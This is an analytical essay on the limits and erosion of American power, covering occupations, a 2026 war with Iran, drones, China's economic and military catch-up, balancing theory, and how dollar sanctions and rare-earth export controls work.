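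The conclusion about China does not depend on the exact ratio. Even at five troops per 1,000 inhabitants, the level in occupied Japan, an occupier would need 7 million troops, more than five times the American active force. Near the end of the Second World War, Imperial Japan had about a million soldiers in China, around two per 1,000 inhabitants, and held the main cities and railways but not most of the countryside. A foreign power could manage with far fewer troops only if millions of Chinese served it, as Indians served Britain, or if machines could do the soldiers' work. Mass collaboration is less likely now than in 1900, and Monteiro calls conquest "a daunting task in an age of nationalism".

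### Winning battles in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan

The United States has tried to secure a friendly government by force in three long wars since 1960. In the table, the costs for Vietnam and Iraq are in 2011 dollars and come from a 2010 Congressional Research Service (CRS) study. The Afghan figure is what the Department of Defense spent on the fighting, as reported in 2021 by the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction.

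| | Peak American force | American military deaths | Military cost | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 543,000 (1969) | about 58,000 | $738 billion | North Vietnam took Saigon in 1975 |
| Iraq, 2003–2011 | about 170,000 (2007) | about 4,500 | $784 billion (to 2010) | Old regime gone; Islamic State took Mosul in 2014 |
| Afghanistan, 2001–2021 | about 100,000 (2010–2011) | about 2,400 | $837 billion | Taliban retook Kabul in 2021 |

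American forces won most of the large battles in all three wars. In Vietnam, the communists suffered heavy losses in the Tet offensive of 1968, but the offensive convinced many Americans that the war would not end soon. North Vietnam could win without defeating the American army, by fighting until the Americans left and then defeating the South Vietnamese government.

Iraq and Afghanistan show how much easier it is to remove a government than to replace it. American forces reached Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003, and in 2001 American air power, working with Afghan militias, drove the Taliban from Kabul in about five weeks. Insurgencies followed in both countries. The United States sent more troops to Iraq in 2007, and violence then fell sharply, partly because of the extra troops and partly because Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda. In Afghanistan, the United States spent nearly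 20 years building an army that collapsed within weeks as the last foreign troops left.

Iraq was only a partial failure by this standard. Saddam Hussein never returned to power, and the political system set up after 2003 is still in place, though Iran has great influence over it. The United States can remove a hostile regime by invading, as it did permanently in Iraq and for only 20 years in Afghanistan, but it has much less control over what replaces that regime.

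### Why a dominant power keeps fighting weak states

Scholars disagree about whether the United States is strong enough to get its way with small countries without fighting. Wohlforth argued in 1999 that a single superpower makes for peace because nobody would dare to oppose it. Monteiro reaches the opposite conclusion. He agrees that most states will accommodate the superpower, but argues that some will resist because it supports their regional enemy, or because they value the existing order so little that they will take risks to change it. He calls these states "recalcitrant minor powers".

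During the Cold War, a weaker state opposed to the United States could look to the other superpower for protection. Without a rival superpower, it has to protect itself, and the surest protection is a nuclear weapon. A nuclear-armed opponent would be almost impossible to coerce or overthrow, so the United States demands that the state give up its nuclear programme. Complying would certainly leave the state vulnerable, so it has reason to refuse and try to get the weapon before it is attacked. Both sides can therefore have good reasons for the choices that lead to war. A war against one such state also gives the others reason to arm faster.

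Monteiro supports this with figures on how often great powers have fought. The United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011 (59%), compared with 16% for the two superpowers during the Cold War and 18% for the great powers between 1816 and 1945. This comparison exaggerates the increase, because the recent figure covers one unusually active country and the earlier figures average it with other powers. But even if the United States had accounted for all 14 of the superpowers' war years between 1946 and 1989, it would have been at war only 32% of the time. The increase is real, although it comes from four wars, and Monteiro says the period is too short to test his theory.

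In 2011 Monteiro gave Iran as an example of a recalcitrant minor power. It had no great-power ally committed to defending it and no nuclear weapon, but it had a nuclear programme that the United States opposed.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and President Trump said they had been "completely and totally obliterated". On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli forces attacked again, on a much larger scale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026), American officials wanted to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, end its support for terrorist groups, and prevent it from ever acquiring a nuclear weapon. Trump also suggested that the attacks might weaken the regime enough for Iranians to overthrow it.

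American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 39 days and soon controlled the air over much of Iran. Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and the strikes destroyed much of Iran's regular surface fleet. CRS cites reports of more than 3,000 deaths in Iran by late March, compared with 13 among American service members. The United States did not follow with a ground invasion. It had about 50,000 personnel in and around the Middle East, less than 3% of the number that the 20-per-1,000 ratio implies for occupying Iran.

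Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel, the Gulf states and American bases. Its attacks also stopped nearly all commercial shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for most of the Gulf's oil. A ceasefire took effect on 8 April, but the strait stayed largely closed and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. In June the two governments announced a preliminary agreement that left the nuclear programme to later talks, as Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk (2026) reported in *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz*. The September update of *U.S. Conflict with Iran* records that the agreement collapsed within weeks and expired in August, with both sides trading limited strikes again.

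By November 2026 the United States had achieved only part of what it set out to do. Khamenei's son Mojtaba had succeeded him, and the regime was still in power. In the spring, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Iran still had "thousands of missiles" and attack drones (Fox News). Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, still refused to disarm. Trump called the war "effectively over" on 9 November, but The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?* (2026) described almost daily attacks on tankers and little sign of a compromise.

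The result is most mixed for shipping. The US Navy had helped bring Gulf crude exports nearly back to their pre-war level by October. Then attacks on ships increased, and the consultancy Rystad Energy estimated that oil flows fell by about 20% in the first half of November, as reported in the newsletter *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*. This is close to what Posen's distinction would predict. The United States commanded the high air and the open sea, but Iran could still threaten a narrow strait along its own coast.

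The United States was rich enough to bear the direct cost of the Iran war. The Pentagon put it at $48.3 billion up to 13 November, about 5% of a year's American military spending, according to the Korea Times' *Iran war costs surpass $48 bil. as lawmakers demand unreleased estimates* (2026). This excludes damage to American bases, for which Daily Sabah's *US Iran war costs reach $48.3B, excluding damaged base repairs* cites outside estimates of $5 billion to $15 billion.

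In its war with Iran, the United States was shorter of missiles than of money. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Last Rounds?* (2026) that the United States may have used more than half of its pre-war stock of four important missile types. It fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, having bought an average of 86 a year over the past decade, according to Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore*. The whole 2003 invasion of Iraq took 802, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). CSIS found that the United States still had enough weapons for the Iran war, because it could switch to cheaper short-range bombs once it had destroyed Iran's air defences. But fighting a much weaker country left it less able to fight China, its main rival, which has stronger defences and against which it would use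 up missiles faster. Japan may also have to wait longer for 400 Tomahawks it has ordered.

### Drones and the American edge

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that drones and AI are eroding the technological lead the American military has long relied on. He thinks both spread too easily for the United States to keep them to itself. During the 39-day campaign, Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones and hit bases that would once have been safely behind the front. The United States lost an E-3 early-warning aircraft, which left only 15 in the fleet. Dawn's *Congressional report details losses of 42 US aircraft in Iran campaign* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service counted 42 American aircraft lost or damaged.

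Scharre thinks the economics favour the attacker. An Iranian Shahed drone costs about $35,000, or as little as $7,000 by some estimates, while a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. Even at the higher drone price, the interceptor costs more than 100 times as much. But CSIS found that American forces rarely used Patriots against cheap drones. They mostly used guns fired from helicopters and other aircraft, and air-to-air missiles, some of which cost about $1 million each. That is still nearly 30 times the price of the drone, so Scharre's point holds, though the gap is smaller. Interceptors costing around $15,000 would remove most of the defender's disadvantage if the United States could make enough of them.

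The United States has been slow to acquire drones in large numbers. Scharre reports that Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. This is a failure of procurement more than of technology. The United States has already built a copy of Iran's Shahed drone that costs about $35,000, but it did not have enough of them to match Iran's salvos.

The war is also strong evidence against the idea that cheap drones have cancelled out American air power. Throughout it, the United States could bomb nearly anything it could find in Iran. CSIS calculated that Iranian drone launches fell by 83% within a week and ballistic missile launches by 90%. In July, Chris Park wrote in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that Iranian attacks had been "unable to diminish" American and allied operations, despite extensive damage to bases.

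Scharre's argument therefore holds better for American defence than for American attack. Drones have not stopped the United States from striking, but they have made it more expensive to protect its bases, partners and merchant shipping. They have also extended the danger far beyond the coastal waters that Posen described.

The war provides less evidence about AI. Scharre expects the American advantage to disappear because Chinese models are only a few months behind, but the war with Iran did not test that. American planners used large language models to rank targets and plan strikes, probably the first significant use of such models in war. This may have helped them hit more targets in less time, but the main American difficulty was that Iran's government could still refuse American terms and threaten the strait after 13,000 strikes.

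## How rivals catch up and combine

Nuclear weapons and distance allow weaker countries to resist the United States. Over decades, these countries can also shrink the American lead by adopting existing technology to grow faster than the United States, and by arming or forming alliances against it. So far, growth has narrowed the gap much more than alliances have, and most of the narrowing since 1980 has come from China.

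### Catch-up growth

A country at the technological frontier has to invent something or find a better way to organise work to become more productive. A poorer country can also buy foreign machines, license designs, invite foreign firms to build factories and avoid the leader's mistakes. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called these the advantages of backwardness. A poor country also gains a great deal by moving workers from farms to factories. But many poor countries have failed to catch up because they lacked schools, investment or a competent government.

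Suppose the leader's economy is *G* times the size of the follower's, and the follower's grows faster by *d* a year. The follower catches up after about ln(*G*)/*d* years. With a fivefold gap and an advantage of six percentage points, catching up takes ln(5)/0.06, or about 27 years. With an advantage of two points, it takes about 80 years. The advantage tends to fall as the follower runs out of things to copy. If it is six points for 15 years and two points after that, the follower is half the leader's size when its growth slows, and it needs another 35 years to catch up.

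China's economy was about a tenth the size of America's at purchasing power parity in 1980 and overtook it in the mid-2010s. That implies China grew six to seven percentage points a year faster on average for some 35 years. Catching up was easier because China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to match the size of its economy.

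| Share of world output | US, market rates | China, market rates | US, PPP | China, PPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | – | – | 27% | 5% |
| 1980 | 25% | 2–3% | 21% | 2% |
| 2000 | 30% | 4% | 20% | 7% |
| 2014 | 22.5% | 13.4% | 16% | 16% |
| 2026 | 25.7% | 16.7% | 14.5% | 19.8% |

The 1950 figures are estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. The rest are based mainly on IMF data, and Brooks and Wohlforth give the market-rate shares for 2014. The apparent fall in China's share between 1950 and 1980 is not real, because Maddison's methods differ from the IMF's and he put China's share in the late 1970s at about 5%.

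The figure for 1945 is the least certain. Most countries had no usable national accounts that year, and official exchange rates did not reflect prices well. The common estimate that the United States produced nearly half of the world's output is probably too high if output is measured in real quantities of goods. Maddison's figures for the United States imply a share of roughly 30 to 35%, depending on how far output had fallen elsewhere.

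Estimates of the American share of world output at the end of the Second World War differ, but the share fell over the next 25 years, largely because Western Europe and Japan rebuilt. The United States helped them with aid and access to its market because it wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union. Measured at market exchange rates, the American share has since fluctuated around a quarter, partly because the value of the dollar changes.

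At market exchange rates, China's economy was about 75% the size of America's in 2021 and is about 65% now. Chinese output has continued to grow faster in real terms, but prices have risen much more in the United States and the yuan has lost value against the dollar. In 2016 Brooks and Wohlforth expected Chinese growth to slow, as it does in most middle-income countries, and cited forecasts ranging from 4% to 8% a year. Growth has since averaged between 5% and 6%, according to official figures.

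Brooks and Wohlforth also doubted that annual output was the right measure, and preferred a United Nations estimate of accumulated wealth, which includes machines, buildings, natural resources and the skills of the population. By that estimate, the United States had $144 trillion in 2010 and China had $32 trillion. Matching wealth built up over generations takes longer than matching a year's output, but fast growth eventually adds to both.

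### The coalition that did not form

Kenneth Waltz expected other states to answer American superiority by becoming great powers themselves. No world government protects states from one another, so they cannot rely on the good intentions of a much stronger country. He thought Germany and Japan would probably turn their wealth into military power, perhaps including nuclear weapons. Christopher Layne made a similar argument in 1993 and expected multipolarity to return between 2000 and 2010.

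Wohlforth replied in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that balancing becomes less likely once one state is far enough ahead. Layne quotes his central claim, that beyond some threshold the leader's power "makes a counterbalance prohibitively costly". A coalition against the United States would have needed several major powers, and each would have preferred to leave the work to the others. Geography was also an obstacle, because the possible members are one another's neighbours, while the United States is an ocean away from Europe and Asia. If China armed heavily, Japan and India would have more reason to fear China than to join it.

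In 2006 Layne admitted that he and Waltz had been wrong, and gave three reasons. They had underestimated how strongly other powers would be drawn to side with the United States as well as against it. They had not foreseen that Russia, China, Germany and Japan would all have serious problems at home. And they had not seen that it is harder to balance against a state that is already dominant than to stop one that is still rising. He still thought that China's rise might gradually prove them right. But balance-of-power theory doesn't say when a new balance will form, so its defenders can always say that more time is needed.

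As Wohlforth expected, no group of major powers formed a military alliance against the United States in the 1990s or 2000s, and Germany and Japan remained American allies. But he was too confident about how long the American lead would last. According to Monteiro, he wrote that no state was likely to match the United States in any underlying element of power for "many decades". China passed the United States in manufacturing around 2010 and in output at purchasing power parity a few years later.

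### What China, Russia and Europe have done

China sped up its military modernisation in the 1990s, after the American victory over Iraq and a crisis over Taiwan in 1995–96. At the time, the United States was about as far ahead as it has ever been. This fits poorly with the simplest form of the threshold idea, in which rivals begin to arm only once the leader's advantage has shrunk. But China was trying to keep American forces away from its coast, which costs far less than matching them around the world.

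In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli put Chinese military spending at $23 billion in 1991 and $228 billion in 2017, in 2015 dollars. That is about a tenfold increase, but the Chinese economy grew by about as much in real terms, so the military's share of output did not rise. China paid for the new forces out of growth, without unusual sacrifice. Layne describes China's approach as "economic prebalancing", in which a state first closes the economic and technological gap so that it can compete militarily later.

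The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, reports in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) that the Chinese military measures itself against the United States as its "strong enemy" and aims to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Its strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from China, far enough to hit the American base on Guam. The Pentagon has an interest in making opponents look formidable, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that this edition uses less alarmed language than recent ones and stresses President Trump's efforts to stabilise relations with China.

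Cooperation between China and Russia is closer to the coalition that Waltz expected, but it is not a full alliance. Their 2001 treaty obliges them to consult in a crisis but not to fight for each other. Russia has sold China fighters and air-defence missiles, and the two countries' bombers have flown joint patrols since 2019. China has supplied Russia with machine tools and electronics that help it make weapons for the war in Ukraine. In 2025 the two together spent a little over half as much on their forces as the United States did. The larger problem for the United States is that a war with one would leave fewer American forces to deter the other.

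Europe has also rearmed, mainly because Russia invaded Ukraine and, since 2025, because European governments trust American protection less. Layne uses the term "leash-slipping" for states that do not fear an attack by the dominant power but arm so that they can conduct an independent foreign policy. Some European projects fit this description. But the United States demanded higher European spending, and NATO members promised it at their 2025 summit partly to please Trump, so it would be odd to count all of that spending as balancing against the United States.

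The political scientist Robert Pape argued in *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005) that states that cannot stop the leader by force can still resist in a weaker way, using diplomacy, international institutions and control of their own territory to delay its military action and make it harder. His main example was the Iraq war of 2003. France, Germany and Russia opposed it at the United Nations, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. The United States lost its planned northern front but still overthrew Saddam Hussein.

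Brooks and Wohlforth answered in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005) that this was ordinary diplomatic disagreement. A government may oppose a war because it thinks the war unwise, or because its voters do, without trying to limit American power in general. Pape's account of Iraq is plausible for France and Russia, whose leaders talked openly of a multipolar world, but less so for Turkey. In any case, soft balancing can make American policies more expensive, but it does not give other countries more ships or larger economies.

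### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

Economic catch-up would matter less for power if rivals could not turn their new wealth into weapons as good as America's. Gilli and Gilli argue that advanced weapons have become so complex that being a latecomer is much less of an advantage in developing them than it used to be. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 uses 5.6 million. Every part can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

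An imitator therefore needs an advanced arms industry before stolen designs are of much use. During the Cold War, Soviet spies found out how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Even complete blueprints leave out much of what engineers learn by trial and error, and that knowledge is spread across thousands of people. A country can also lose this knowledge. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to recreate Fogbank, a material for its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the specialists had gone.

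Gilli and Gilli test the argument by comparing two attempts at imitation. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships, and its naval leaders had discouraged research on turbines. It still had comparable ships within three to five years, because its steel and chemical industries could supply much of what it needed.

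China had more help when it set out to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth aircraft, and it obtained the wreckage of an older American stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999. It also spent about $22 billion developing a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015. The resulting aircraft, the J-20, entered service in 2017 with engines that were too weak, and Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22 in several respects.

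They conclude that copying saved China little. By their figures, the J-20 cost only 14 to 20% less than the F-22, and both aircraft took about 20 years from the start of the project to service. But their dates also show that China fielded its fighter 12 years after the United States did. A lag that long helps the leader only if it keeps improving its own equipment, and the United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011.

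The comparison is also weak because countries can buy what they cannot make. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, and that governments restrict exports because technical difficulty does not stop technology from spreading. In the early 1980s, for example, the Soviet Union breached Western export rules to buy accurate milling machines for making submarine propellers from the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine, with controls from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. Its later submarines were quieter, though experts disagree about how much the machines contributed.

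In 2016, Brooks and Wohlforth extended the argument from single weapons to whole armed forces. A country builds up its forces over decades, so China could match American military spending for several years and still be far behind. Catching up also takes longer because weapons have become more complex. Developing a combat aircraft took about five years in the 1960s and takes 15 to 20 today. Brooks and Wohlforth wrote that China's nuclear-powered attack submarines were roughly comparable to those the United States built in the 1950s.

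They also thought past rising powers were a poor guide to China. The Soviet Union challenged the United States with an economy about half as large, but its weapons technology was comparable in the first half of the Cold War. China was approaching the United States in economic size, but from a much lower technological level. So they expected many decades to pass between economic parity and a credible Chinese bid to become a superpower, by which they meant a state able to use a full range of military power all over the world.

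### How the argument has aged

Since then, China has progressed faster than either article suggested. National Security Journal puts the number of J-20s at more than 300, while the United States built fewer than 200 F-22s. Chinese engines have replaced the Russian ones that early J-20s used, and a second stealth fighter, the J-35, has entered service. But the number of aircraft is weak evidence of their quality, and no J-20 has fought another modern fighter.

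Aircraft carriers provide a clearer test. Gilli and Gilli noted that China's J-15 naval fighter could take off from a carrier's ski-jump ramp only with half its fuel or with just four missiles. In November 2025 China commissioned its third carrier, the *Fujian*, as Chomsky reported in *U.S. Department of War report outlines Chinese military growth and security risks*. Its electromagnetic catapults let aircraft take off with heavier loads, and only the newest American carrier also has them. According to *China Report*, published by NGAUS, the association of American National Guard officers, the Pentagon believes that China plans to have nine carriers by 2035. The United States has 11 today. China will still have much less experience of operating carriers far from home.

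China has pulled ahead of the United States in some areas. Trimble reports in *Has China Caught Up To U.S. Fighter Engine Technology?* that since 2015 China has deployed an air-to-air missile with a longer range than Raytheon's most advanced one, and fielded a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon before the United States did. Brooks and Wohlforth had noted that China advanced fastest in missiles, where there is less to learn.

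China's record in submarines and military organisation is worse. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025), a summary of the Pentagon's findings, lists widespread removals of generals and admirals and a vessel that sank at its pier. American officials had earlier identified the vessel as the first of a new class of nuclear-powered attack submarine. The Pentagon also found that China was adding nuclear warheads more slowly than before.

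The evidence partly supports the complexity argument. Copying the most advanced weapons is slow and expensive, and China remains well behind in its ability to fight far from home. But for fighters and carriers, at least, the delay has been closer to one or two decades than to many. Complexity also protects the American lead better than American control, since China can contest the waters near its coast with missiles it already makes well.

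### Spreading a technology widely

Adopting an invention can matter more to an economy as a whole than making it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that adoption decided which states gained most from past industrial revolutions. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, which improve work in many industries at once, while many other accounts say that a country rises by dominating new industries, such as cotton textiles or chemicals. General-purpose technologies spread over decades, and the countries that benefit most train large numbers of ordinary engineers, set common technical standards and connect universities with firms.

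Ding's case from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries compares Germany with the United States. Germany had the more impressive science and dominated some of the newest industries. On the eve of the First World War it made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes, and the United States imported most of the dyes it used. Yet the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and the manufacture of interchangeable parts. American factories applied these methods to guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. An 1862 law funded colleges that taught engineering, and from the 1860s American firms began to adopt standard screw threads so that parts from different makers would fit together.

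The case shows that leadership in an advanced industry did not guarantee economic leadership. It is weaker evidence that diffusion was the main cause, because the United States also had more land, raw materials and people than Germany, and a much larger home market. Ding's book covers only three industrial revolutions, too few to separate these causes with much confidence. His theory is also about economic leadership, and it is compatible with Gilli and Gilli's findings because knowledge of machine tools or electricity can spread through thousands of firms while knowledge of how to build a stealth fighter stays within a few.

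Under Ding's theory, the evidence about China is mixed. In a 2023 article, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, he found that China ranked much higher on measures of innovation than on measures of how widely its economy adopted new technology. Manufacturing looks different, as Chinese factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body.

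## Sanctions, trade chokepoints and countermeasures

The United States can also pressure other countries without fighting, by restricting their access to dollars, technology and customers. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States had sanctions in force against governments, firms or individuals in 113 countries in 2023, and that it accounts for almost half of all sanctions cases in most years. Sanctions don't require landing troops and are unlikely to provoke nuclear retaliation. Their main weakness is that targets can adapt to them.

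### How control of a network becomes power

Much of the world's money and information passes through a few hubs, which nobody planned as weapons. A bank gains most from joining the payment network that other banks already use, so the largest network tends to keep growing. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that a government with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can read what passes through, which the paper calls the "panopticon effect" after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every cell. It can also shut others out, which the paper calls the "chokepoint effect".

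Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. In 1992 SWIFT refused to give its records to an international body that fights money laundering. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records, and SWIFT gave in, partly because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. The Treasury used the records to trace terrorist finance.

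In 2012 the United States and the EU used SWIFT as a chokepoint. A US Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks, and the EU then banned SWIFT from serving the banks on the EU's sanctions list. Iran's main banks, including its central bank, lost access. Regaining access became one of Iran's chief aims in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement.

A country at the center of a network also needs suitable laws to exploit its position. Farrell and Newman point out that American agencies collected huge amounts of foreign internet traffic, but that the government had few legal powers to make American internet companies cut other countries off. It also believed that an open internet served its interests. Some markets, such as oil, have many sellers and buyers and no hub to control.

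### A dollar sanction step by step

Suppose a Turkish importer owes an Indian supplier $1 million. Few Turkish or Indian banks can settle large dollar payments on their own, so the two companies' banks each keep a correspondent account, an account at another bank, usually in New York. The importer's bank tells its American correspondent to pay the correspondent of the supplier's bank. Because the money moves between two American banks, American law applies to the payment, even though neither company has done any business in the United States.

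To sanction the Turkish bank, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control would first add it to a public list. American banks would then have to freeze any of its money they held and stop dealing with it. The Turkish bank would lose its correspondent accounts, so it could no longer pay in dollars directly.

The bank might then ask a bank in a third country to pay on its behalf. That payment would still go through New York, and a bank that hid the real customer would break American law. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to doing this for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion.

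Secondary sanctions apply even if a transaction involves no dollars and no Americans. The United States threatens to cut foreign banks and companies off from its financial system if they deal with the target. Most of them need that access far more than they need the target's business, and many drop legal business too for fear of making a mistake. The threat works badly on firms with little to lose. The United States cut off China's Bank of Kunlun in 2012 for handling Iranian payments, but the bank kept handling them because it did little other business in dollars.

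### How often sanctions work

*The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest collection of sanctions cases, with 1,547 between 1950 and 2023. The New York Times (2022) reported that the database's compilers, using an earlier version, found that those imposing sanctions had at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals and fully achieved about 35%.

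These rates depend heavily on how researchers count. Of the 455 cases in which senders cited human rights, about 40% ended in full or partial success, 5% in a negotiated settlement and 15% in failure, while the other 40% are still in force. The success rate is 40% of all cases but about two-thirds of those that have ended. The database also relies on official announcements, and a government that wants to drop a useless sanction has a good reason to declare success. Felbermayr and colleagues themselves advise caution about such declarations when they come after many years.

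An older dispute shows how much counts of successful sanctions depend on judgement. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 cases, about a third. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape reviewed those 40 and accepted only five, less than 5% of all cases. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. His standard is strict, since sanctions may contribute to a result that force completes, but it is the right one for judging what economic pressure can achieve alone.

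Counting only the sanctions that senders impose creates a bias in the other direction, understating how often sanctions work. A government that expects sanctions to hurt may give way when threatened, so the sanctions imposed fall mostly on stubborn targets. Counting threats as well raises the success rate.

The averages are a poor guide to great powers, because most senders are much larger than their targets. Success also depends on the goal. Sanctions to prevent a war have succeeded more often than sanctions to end one, and attempts to destabilise a government have usually failed.

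### Russia since 2022

Russia is the hardest case for sanctions so far. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT and restricted trade in energy and technology. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, almost all scholars expected serious economic damage but did not expect Russia to withdraw.

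The damage was smaller than many people expected. In April 2022 the IMF forecast that the Russian economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. By official figures it shrank by less than 2%, then grew by more than 4% in both 2023 and 2024 and by about 1% in 2025. This growth overstates how well Russians were doing, since a shell fired in Ukraine counts as output just as a car does. The central bank raised its interest rate to 21% in late 2024 to contain inflation. Nobody knows how fast Russia would have grown without sanctions, but it could clearly afford to keep fighting.

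Trade diversion explains much of this. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 reduced Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by about 24%, relative to its trade with others. Over the same period, trade with China, India and Turkey became cheaper for Russia. China and India took about 26% of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75% in early 2023.

These new ties seem unlikely to have left Russia better off overall, though Yalcin and colleagues raise the possibility. Russia had to sell its oil at a discount and pay middlemen for Western parts, and it could have traded more with Asia before the war if that had been more profitable. The more cautious finding, that diverted trade made up for much of the loss, is enough to explain why sanctions did not stop the war.

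Secondary sanctions reduced some of this trade. In December 2023 the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry, and Chinese and Turkish banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments. The threat made imports slower and more expensive, but four years of sanctions did not make Russia withdraw from Ukraine.

### Why use wears the instrument down

When one government uses a chokepoint, others learn that they could be next. Suppose a country gains *b* a year by using a hub instead of the best alternative, would lose *L* if the hub's owner shut it out, and puts the yearly chance of that at *p*. It should leave once *pL* is greater than *b*. With invented figures of $1 billion for *b* and $50 billion for *L*, it should leave when *p* rises above 2%. Even a small risk of exclusion can therefore justify building an expensive substitute, which makes the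 next threat weaker.

Russia began preparing for sanctions after the West first threatened its access to SWIFT in 2014. It built its own messaging system and payment cards, and cut the dollar's share of its reserves from about 46% at the start of 2018 to about 11% four years later. The reserves protected Russia less well than the payment systems did, because it had moved much of the money into euros and the EU froze those too. Russia has since relied less on both currencies. A Kremlin official claimed that they made up only 15% of its international settlements in 2025, according to the Russian news site Realnoe Vremya (*Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до максимума с 2014 года*, 2026).

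American allies could do more damage to the system than Russia, since they already host some of the hubs. But building an alternative is hard even for them. After the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, Britain, France and Germany set up a channel for trading with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

A target can also look for a chokepoint of its own. China has found several.

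### The rare-earth dispute

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemical properties. Some are used in the powerful magnets in electric motors, missiles and fighter aircraft. Rare earths are fairly common in the ground but difficult and dirty to separate, and most countries left that work to China. In 2024 China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

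China first used related minerals against the United States in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers in retaliation for wider American controls on chip technology. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring a licence for every export shipment of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford stopped production at its Chicago plant for a week. The two governments agreed to lower tariffs in May, but the licences continued to dominate their talks.

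The dispute escalated again in the autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of the foreign companies on its blacklist. On 9 October China announced controls on more rare earths and on the technology for mining and refining them. It also planned to require licences for foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). The United States has long applied similar rules to foreign goods made with American technology. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software to China.

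Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China postponed the October controls and later suspended the ban on the three minerals. The United States reduced its tariffs and, as Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025) reported, suspended its new rule on subsidiaries for a year. China kept its April licensing system. The White House said China would issue general licences covering many shipments and called this the "de facto removal" of the controls. Two weeks later, China had not confirmed the licensing plan, according to NDTV Profit's *China, US Still To Agree On Rare Earth Deal Weeks After Talks*.

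In November 2026 the two sides extended the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. China also extended the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January. It still requires licences and still forbids exports to American military users, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). American officials complain that China has not fully delivered the minerals it promised. China objects to new American limits on its use of AI chips in overseas data centres. On 25 November the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

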